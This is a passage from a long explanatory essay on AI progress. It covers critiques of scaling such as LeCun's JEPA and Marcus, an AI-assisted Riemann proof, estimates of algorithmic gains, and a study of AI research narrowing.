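LeCun objects to language models predicting raw data, because a model that predicts every word or pixel has to account for many details that do not matter. For example, a system that predicts every pixel in a video of a car on a tree-lined road must predict how each leaf will move. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what comes next, which can omit details such as the movement of the leaves.

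JEPA uses two networks called encoders, each of which turns part of a video into a list of numbers. The first encoder, E, summarises the part that the system can see, x. The second, E′, summarises the part that is hidden from it, y. A third network, the predictor P, then tries to work out the second summary from the first:

error = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

Training reduces this error. But the error would also be zero if both encoders produced the same numbers for every video, and they would have learned nothing useful. Designers have to prevent this, for instance by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first instead of training it directly.

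Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model in this way on more than a million hours of internet video. It then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a version of the model how actions change a scene. To plan a movement, the robot predicts the results of various possible actions and chooses those that bring it closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using the model followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

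Sixty-two hours is very little practice for a robot, so the result supports LeCun's idea that a system should first learn how the world works by watching it. But a million hours of video would take 114 years to watch without a break, so V-JEPA 2, like language models, needs far more experience than a child does.

The argument about unnecessary detail is also weaker for text than for video, because people leave out most irrelevant detail when they write. Predicting words well may also require a model to form abstract summaries. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the search for alternatives, says that language models have had to build complex internal representations of language to predict as well as they do. LeCun and his colleagues hope their systems will one day plan abstract projects, such as entering a new market, but so far these systems can plan only fairly short and specific tasks.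 V-JEPA 2 shows that there is another way to learn some physical skills, but it does not show that language models cannot learn them.

### How the predictions turned out

Gary Marcus has argued against deep learning for longer than most. In January 2018, he listed ten major hurdles for deep learning, including its need for data and its failure to generalize, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018). His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), appeared in Nautilus that March. It opens with a failed prediction from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

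Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a claim that remains open. Many readers took the title to mean that progress was about to stop. On that reading it was wrong, because GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and reasoning models followed.

| Who and when | Prediction or expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Too optimistic; AI had not replaced radiologists by 2022 |
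| Marcus, 2018 | Data hunger and poor generalization will hold deep learning back | Both problems remain, but models have become far more capable |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling alone will not produce AGI | Unsettled |
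| Jonathan Keating, mathematician, before October 2026 | He will not live to see a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Wrong; an OpenAI model proved it in October 2026 |

LeCun made his prediction in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and said it would hold even for a "GPT-5000". It was a good prediction in that anybody could test it. The claims that have survived, such as Marcus's about AGI, are mostly hard to test. Five examples are too few to show how reliable critics are in general, but they suggest that vagueness helps predictions last longer.

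The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking case, because experts changed their view of the problem so quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt led to a new result about a related question. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 6 October OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a step towards the full hypothesis. Alpöge published the full proof on 20 November.

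At first Alpöge steered the search toward particular approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude's share of the work grew, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, Lean specialists confirmed that all the files passed, that the final statement matched Riemann's hypothesis, and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis.

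Some sceptics believe that language models can only recombine what people have already written. The quasi-Riemann proof is partly consistent with this. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says it uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but had not managed to put together, but his first impression of the full proof was that it is very different. Even if it turns out to consist of familiar ideas, nobody had been able to combine them since 1859, so being able only to recombine existing ideas would no longer be much of a limit.

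The proof is weaker evidence against Sutskever and Sutton. Mathematics has plenty of written material, and Lean can immediately check whether each step of a model's proof is valid. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Success in mathematics does not show that a model could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, with nobody to grade its work.

### What models still do badly

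Tests from 2026 show several remaining weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety's summer newsletter, *AISN #77*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 46.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date, and a score below 50% would not be evidence of a ceiling anyway.

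Long tasks are a more practical problem. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks. But they had improved so quickly since March that this weakness does not look like a fixed limit either.

Models are also much better at finding some results than at explaining them. The original Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines of code, and Alpöge admitted that he did not understand all of its arguments. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, which is still far too long for most mathematicians to enjoy reading. Mowshowitz also thinks that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits Amodei's concern that scaling might reach a limit on tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as writing a novel.

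### Is it still the same method?

In 2022 critics were mostly describing a network that had learned to predict text and answered immediately. The Claude model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis had also been trained with reinforcement learning, could reason at length, and could check its work with Lean. Whether its success refutes the critics depends on how many of these additions count as part of the method they criticised.

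Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with classical AI, which follows explicit rules. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to the fast, reflexive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, and classical AI to the slower, deliberate System Two. He thinks people need both, and that combining them would improve AI but would not be sufficient. *Gary Marcus*, an online guide from You On AI, attributes to him the remark that systems with added reasoning and tools have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

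He has a point, since Lean follows explicit rules and the proof would have been very hard to trust without it. But Lean only accepted or rejected the steps. The neural network came up with them, and did most of the slow, deliberate thinking that Marcus expected classical AI to provide. The network's basic design had also not changed, though Marcus had argued that general intelligence would require new designs.

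The critics of pure scaling have a stronger case if scaling means pretraining alone. OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o mainly because of what the company did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 did not catch up with o1 despite having a better base model, though larger base models might have done so eventually.

A critic who attributes every success to the latest addition can never be proved wrong, and neither can a defender who calls every new system a language model. It would be fairer for both sides to agree in advance on the system and on something it supposedly cannot do. For example, Patel guessed that new researchers at SSI become useful within about six months. A follower of Sutton could predict that no model with fixed parameters will become as useful in an unfamiliar research group in that time, whatever notes and software it uses. If one did, Sutton's objection would have failed by that standard.

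## How much past progress came from new ideas, and could they have come sooner?

Developers in 2026 build language models with better methods and vastly more compute than in 2012. A shortage of ideas would matter little if compute explained nearly all of the improvement, but if ideas explained much of it, progress was slower than it could have been whenever researchers overlooked a good one. Estimates of the compute saved by better methods help show how much ideas contributed, and the history of when people first had the means to try those methods helps show whether they could have come sooner.

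### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a quarter of the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Any remainder calculated this way also includes the errors in the other estimates.

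Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected the test results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the 2022 scaling law in which methods improve steadily:

L = A/(N × e^(g × t))^a + B/(D × e^(h × t))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve. If g is 0.7, for example, a model performs like one from a year earlier with twice as many parameters. The team left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

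"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so compute contributed more than methods did.

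The team also estimated how much compute and algorithms each contributed to the improvement between particular pairs of models. They averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which a developer could have added the factors, which splits any joint effect by convention. By this method, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithmic share was about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

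These estimates are shaky because nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and the method cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that extra training text seems to help far less in Ho's data than in controlled experiments. Underestimating the effect of text means attributing some of its gains to the passage of time. Whitfill roughly estimates that the true rate could be nine times slower, which would leave only about a 3-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

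Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on the level of performance researchers choose. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, the halving time was less than a month.

### Ideas that are worth more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

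Most of the changes saved very little. A newer way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, gave 1.17. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

The changes were worth even less in combination. When the team reverted four of them at once, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates their value. The team compares such tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

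Including the move from LSTMs to transformers, the total gain at this scale was 7.9-fold, which is more than Whitfill's correction would allow but far below 22,000-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raised the team's total to only 76-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The reducible loss was about 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM and 74.9/C^0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components, where C is compute. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

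| Compute for the transformer | Compute for an LSTM with the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 times |
| 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 60 times |
| 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 times |

Suppose a developer adopted the transformer in 2017, trained it with 10^18 operations, and then changed nothing except to raise compute to 10^22. The developer's methods would seem to have improved about twentyfold compared with an LSTM, from 60 to 1,300, without any new ideas, but would not have improved at all compared with the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about a series of recent models, whose methods improve by 63% a year or not at all, depending on which older network they are compared with.

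Crediting compute alone would be just as misleading, because a developer who stayed with LSTMs would have gained much less from the same chips. Part of the gain required both more compute and a better architecture.

For a typical leading model of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations, the team estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, correcting the balance between model size and training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they examined contributes 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and on that scale the first two changes make up 88% of the total.

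The total is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller. Epoch AI also warns that the estimate extrapolates from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, an earlier study of speech also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, so we can be more confident that transformers scale better than about how much better.

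### Better text and lower prices

Some of the progress that appears to come from better algorithms comes from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs published from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 operations. On a set of fairly easy tests, newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Their yearly figure for both together implies a joint gain of about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44-fold, so here too they overstate the total.

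Training text improved mainly because researchers got better at choosing it. In 2019 they used web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 they were training small programs to predict which pages would help a model. Most of the newer collections come from the same public web archive, so better selection came largely from ideas and patient testing. Patel and Han caution that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing failures that are rare in small runs. Measures of compute saved don't include this benefit.

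Prices have fallen even faster than the training compute needed for a given level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

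This is the price of using models, so its decline also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One likely reason is that the first company to reach that score can briefly charge extra.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of better methods by looking only at openly available models, which many companies can offer, and dividing out the falling price of chips. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that cites this figure, attributes most of it to distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a large one. If so, even cheap models depend on someone having already paid for an expensive one.

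### Is bigger better?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, gives ideas much more credit than scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the question of whether bigger is always better a decades-old debate at the heart of computer science. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that bigger is not always better.

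Hooker's best evidence is that small new models beat much larger old ones, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion. Aya 23, a model from Hooker's former lab, outperforms BLOOM even though it has less than a twentieth as many parameters. She finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

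Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The small Llama 3 had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but took only about five times less compute, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Meta also trained a version with 70 billion parameters on the same text, and it was clearly better than the small one. Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods improve quickly, but they compare new methods with old ones. They do not show that a larger model built with the new methods would be no better.

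Her argument that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not what a model can do, is harder to rebut, and the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 supports it. The small training runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models also support her, at least if we count only the final run.

### Two explanations of why ideas win

If a few ideas account for most of the gain from better methods, their timing matters a great deal. There are two well-known explanations of why some ideas succeed and others take decades to catch on.

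Richard Sutton published one of them in 2019 as *The Bitter Lesson*. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises its argument that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, and general methods that use growing compute keep beating those programs. In chess, for instance, programs that used massive search on specialised hardware defeated programs that relied on human knowledge of the game. Researchers resist the lesson because building in their own knowledge is satisfying.

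The reception of GPT-3 in 2020 fits this account. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay on Gwern.net, many people scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores. Its writer was an early believer in scaling and may remember the doubters unfairly, but the present boom did begin with GPT-3.

Hooker gave the other explanation in her 2020 paper *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software that happen to exist, not because it is better than its rivals. Manufacturers designed graphics chips for video games, but the chips are also very good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. An equally good idea that needed a different kind of chip might still be undeveloped.

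Sutton and Hooker both treat compute as decisive, but Sutton expects the best general method to win eventually, while Hooker thinks the method that won may have done so by chance. Neither gives much weight to the simpler possibility that the hardware was ready and nobody had the idea. Four cases help show how often each of these happened.

| Case | Main ingredients available | Success | What the success needed |
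|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 1970 to 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | About 5 × 10^17 operations on two graphics chips, and a million labelled pictures |
| Transformer | 2014 to 2016 | 2017 | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 operations on eight graphics chips |
| Balance of model size and text | 2020 | Chinchilla, 2022 | Over 400 test models with up to 16 billion parameters |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 2022 | o1, 2024 | A capable base model, and relatively little further compute |

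### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no widely known way to train them, and many turned to other approaches.

The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the solution in 1970. His method, now called backpropagation, works backwards through a calculation to find how much each number in it contributed to the final error. Paul Werbos discussed using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but most researchers learned of it only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. The computers of the 1970s were powerful enough to train a network of a few units to solve Minsky and Papert's problem, but researchers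 had overlooked the method or never heard of it.

From 1986 on, hardware was the main obstacle. LeCun trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in 1989, but recognising ordinary photographs took far more compute. At ten million operations a second, a generous figure for a workstation of that time, training the photograph-recognition network AlexNet would have taken about 1,600 years. In 2012, Sutskever and its other designers trained it in less than a week on two graphics chips, a number he gives and their paper confirms.

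Better methods could have shortened this wait somewhat. Ho and colleagues recount that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022 and cut its errors by 60% with modern training techniques, without making it larger. They also report that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. If computers double in power every two years, a factor of 44 equals about 11 years of hardware progress, so somebody who knew 2019's methods could in principle have matched AlexNet around 2001.

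In practice this would have been very hard. Researchers discovered many of those methods by experimenting on networks at least as large as AlexNet. They also needed training examples, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that AlexNet learned from, did not appear until 2009.

Sutton's account explains why AlexNet replaced programs that relied on image features chosen by experts. Hooker's account better explains the timing, because the breakthrough came soon after ordinary researchers could buy and program powerful graphics chips.

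### The transformer

The transformer's most important ingredient is attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word instead of passing information along one word at a time. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network in 2014. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published the main techniques for keeping deep networks trainable. In 2017, a team at Google built the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the word-by-word processing.

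Sutskever's limit of 64 chips is correct, but the first transformers needed far fewer. The Google team's paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, describes training on a single machine with eight graphics chips, which took 12 hours for the standard model and three and a half days for the larger one. Google had trained a translation system on 96 chips the year before, so it could have tested the transformer at least a year earlier, and probably as soon as attention existed.

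If somebody had got a transformer to work in 2014, its advantage would probably have been hard to miss. The compute for notable models grew roughly fourfold a year in this period, so budgets in 2014 were about 70 times smaller than in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at 77 times for the compute of 2017, and the same fit gives about 20 times for 2014. If that extrapolation is anywhere near right, the delay of up to three years was mostly because nobody had thought of the idea.

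The transformer is often cited as an example of the hardware lottery because it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, while an LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of the chip idle. But Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by arithmetic operations rather than hours, so idle time did not hurt the LSTM's result, and the transformer still did much better. Suitable hardware probably helped the transformer spread faster, but it was also the better idea, at least among those that had been carefully tuned.

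### Models too large for their data

In January 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published scaling laws for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should each grow about threefold.

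GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling formula implies that a smaller model trained on more data would have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the correction reduced the compute leading models needed by a factor of 2 to 4.

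Later researchers traced the mistake to several causes. Kaplan's team had used small models, left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of its count of model size, and given models of every size an equally long warm-up, the opening phase of training in which updates to the model gradually get larger. Correcting the last two didn't require more chips.

However, small experiments gave little sign that the 2020 advice was wrong. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute a developer would save by switching to the 2022 advice. The formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 operations and a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20, but 1.8 at 10^21 and 3.7 at about 10^22. A university researcher could therefore have tested the 2020 advice at small scale and found no problem with it.

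Before it paid for GPT-3, OpenAI could have found the problem with a test of 10^21 operations, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The two-year delay was mainly a failure of judgment by the few organisations that could have run the test. Neither Sutton's account nor Hooker's explains the delay, because both recipes used the same networks, chips and amount of compute.

### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

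By early 2022 the idea behind OpenAI's o1 was public. Researchers at Google had shown that chains of thought help language models solve problems. In a paper called *STaR*, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. This improved its results. OpenAI released o1 two and a half years later, in September 2024.

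Part of this wait was for better base models. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer after the model has produced one. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer is 81%. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, that falls to 0.16%, and nearly all of the compute is wasted. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI likewise thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time.

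OpenAI no longer had this problem after it finished training GPT-4 in 2022. The remaining delay of about two years was mainly due to research and engineering, since reinforcement learning still took little compute. OpenAI had noticed GPT-4's skill with chains of thought and was trying to develop it, so the delay is hard to call a failure of imagination. The other large developers had less excuse, since they could read the published papers too, but outsiders don't know what they tried privately.

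Sutton's explanation fits this case best. Earlier attempts to make computers reason relied on hand-written rules, and a general learning method overtook them once it had enough compute. But the method had to start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, a step that Sutton himself objects to.

### The danger of hindsight

Hardware caused the longest delay in these cases, from 1986 to 2012. The delays that better judgment could have prevented mostly lasted about two or three years, apart from the neglect of backpropagation in the 1970s and early 1980s. When leading developers increase their compute fivefold a year, losing even two years matters, though much less than losing decades.

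However, four famous successes are a biased sample. Building a network around attention seems the obvious choice in hindsight, but in 2014 it was one of many promising proposals, and most of the others have since disappeared from the textbooks. Suppose 50 ideas looked equally good and a team needed six months to test each one. Testing them in random order, the team would take nearly 13 years on average to reach the right one. Compared with that, the two or three years that now look like a lapse would be remarkably quick.

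There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some good ideas disappeared without being tested properly. For years, researchers believed that stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way of adjusting a network's parameters, was much worse for transformers than a newer method called Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite recent work that found the gap is very small with the right settings. Researchers had given up on the older method because they used it with the wrong settings, and nobody knows how many other ideas they have rejected for similar reasons.

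We can judge an idea more fairly before we know how it turns out. Chen and colleagues have revived the idea, which dates back to at least 2015, of starting training with a shallow network and adding layers along the way. They found a gain of 1.55 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. They suspect that earlier researchers missed the growing advantage because they did not find the best settings for each design at each scale. If the projection is right, developers have overlooked a useful idea for about a decade. But many gains seen in small experiments vanish in larger ones, and a test at 10^25 operations would take more than 8,000 times the compute of the team's largest run.

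## Has AI research narrowed to fewer ideas?

A useful idea can go unused for years if most researchers are working on something else. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that this is increasingly happening in AI. They think each breakthrough attracts so many researchers that the field uses up the variety of ideas needed for the next one. If they are right, the success of language models is helping to create a shortage of ideas that will limit future research.

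The team analysed 7,180,635 computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, taken from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They also analysed 73,089 peer reviews and the publication histories of 3.7 million researchers.

### How unevenly researchers spread their attention

For each paper, Lu and colleagues picked out ten keywords, the words that were frequent in its abstract but rare in others. They counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year, and then calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts. Economists use this coefficient to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly everything. With n keywords sorted from the least common, x1, to the most common, xn, the formula is:

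G = 2 × (1 × x1 + 2 × x2 + … + n × xn) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n

The table applies it to a tiny field with four keywords and 100 uses among them.

| Uses of each keyword | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 |
| 7, 18, 27, 48 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 97 | 0.72 |

In the real data, the coefficient stayed close to 0.26 for decades, began to rise in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and reached 0.33 by 2025. That rise is about the same as the difference between the second and third rows of the table. The field has narrowed noticeably, but it is still far from having only one topic. The coefficient hardly moved after AlexNet in 2012, so the evidence that breakthroughs concentrate attention comes from only one case.

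The coefficient covers all of computer science, and AI grew from 40% of the field's papers to more than 55% over the same eight years. Words common in AI would therefore have become more common across the field even if AI researchers were pursuing as many different ideas as before. Lu and colleagues give no separate coefficient for AI.

The growing number of papers could also have raised the coefficient. In a very small sample, nearly every keyword appears once and the coefficient is close to 0. As the sample grows, common words appear many times while new rare words still appear only once, so the coefficient can rise even if nobody's interests have changed. The team checked that the result held with 5 or 15 keywords per paper, but did not repeat the analysis with the same number of papers from each year. However, computer science grew for decades before 2017 without such a rise, so growth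 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Lu and colleagues also tracked movement between fields. They sorted papers into AI, theory and systems (which includes networks, databases and security), and labelled each researcher by the field they published in most that year. Of the 918,862 changes of label over all 36 years, 53.81% ended in AI. A researcher who alternated between AI and systems would count as moving every year, and half of those moves would end in AI, so the percentage is less dramatic than it sounds. AI gained more researchers than it lost in every one of the 36 years, so the movement began long before the transformer.

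The team describes the researchers most likely to switch to AI as mid-career, with a peak at age 31.8. But they define age as years since a person's first paper, so somebody who first published at 25 would reach the peak at about 57.

Reviewers' average self-rated confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a scale of 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have joined the pool of reviewers and that reviewers receive more papers outside their expertise. Both explanations are plausible, but the team measured neither. The mix of conferences also changed. Before 2021, all the reviews came from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and most of the other conferences entered the data only in 2023 or later.

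### Counting nouns as ideas

Lu and colleagues track ideas by treating every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They call a noun stable if at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years. A noun is new in the first year it is stable and dead after three consecutive years of not being stable, although it can later come back. The share of new nouns rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell after each rise.

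New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Transformer" was already a common word in electrical engineering, and "attention" was common everywhere, so the transformer, the most important invention of 2017, probably added neither word to the list. Yet the name of a new product or disease, such as Covid-19, would count as a new idea. The team found the same pattern with phrases, but counted only those made up of a noun and the words before it, which would include "large language model" but not "chain of thought".

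The team then counted the nouns in circulation each year and fitted an S-shaped curve, like those ecologists use for an animal population that grows until its habitat can support no more:

L(t) = n0 + K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − t0)))

Here n0 is the starting level, K is the room for growth, r is the growth rate and t0 is the midpoint. From a later year, td, the team multiplied the curve by e^(−s × (t − td)), where s is the rate of decline, so that the number of nouns could fall below the ceiling. They fitted separate curves to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The number of nouns eventually fell modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer, and it seemed to be turning down again after 2022.

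This curve has six adjustable constants, while the period from 2012 to 2017 has at most six yearly counts. Almost any series that rises and then dips would fit well, so the good fit is little evidence that ideas behave like animal populations.

The recent downturn may come from the way Lu and colleagues counted. They treat a noun as stable in a given year only if it appears again the next year, and their data end in 2025, so 2024 is the last year they could measure properly. Their copy of OpenAlex dates from December 2025 and could not yet have included all of that year's papers, so some nouns from 2024 would have failed the test only because the catalogue was incomplete. That would make the curve turn down where it does. They also write that the period after 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

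Another difficulty is that money and compute poured into AI in the same years, so researchers may have followed the jobs and funding, whatever they thought of the methods. To address this, the team repeated the analysis in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. New nouns rose and fell there around the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method that came mostly from universities. They did so again, more weakly, after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program learned to predict protein shapes. This suggests that the pattern does not require a dominant industry, though structural biology is only one other field and the counts have the same weaknesses.

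### Exhaustion and the progress of 2026

Convergence can be healthy. The historian Thomas Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers share a framework and work through the problems it raises. Lu and colleagues accept that such concentration can be efficient, but argue that a field can make full use of its current methods while keeping enough variety to develop their successors, and that its institutions determine whether it does. Since nobody can predict which line of work will lead to the next breakthrough, they want conferences, universities and funders to protect variety now.

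The long neglect of neural networks before AlexNet supports their argument, but they have not shown that less variety delays the next breakthrough. They measured words in papers, not the abilities of models, and have only three breakthroughs to compare. By their own dating, the transformer came five years after AlexNet and large language models came five years after the transformer, so the narrowing that began in 2017 did not lengthen the wait.

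The faster improvement of 2026, including the fall in base-model loss, is consistent with their main argument. They expect the current methods to be hard to replace, and most of the progress in 2026 came from developing those methods further with much more compute. Leading companies also publish little of what they learn, so the ideas behind their latest models may be missing from OpenAlex. If so, research is more varied than the public papers suggest.

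The two do conflict if the paper means that narrowing has already weakened AI research. Lu and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that the field's "creative capacity is being eroded". If narrowing had begun to hold back language models by 2025, progress should have slowed the following year, unless extra resources made up for the loss. A better test would compare parts of the field over the next decade. If Lu and colleagues are right, the parts that narrowed most should produce the fewest new methods.

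### What other measures show

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at AI alone. They took papers posted on arXiv by August 2020 and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. For every pair of topics, one of their measures multiplies the two topics' shares of the research together and by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. Two topics are far apart if few papers combine them, so a field divided evenly between two unrelated topics scores higher than one divided evenly between two similar topics.

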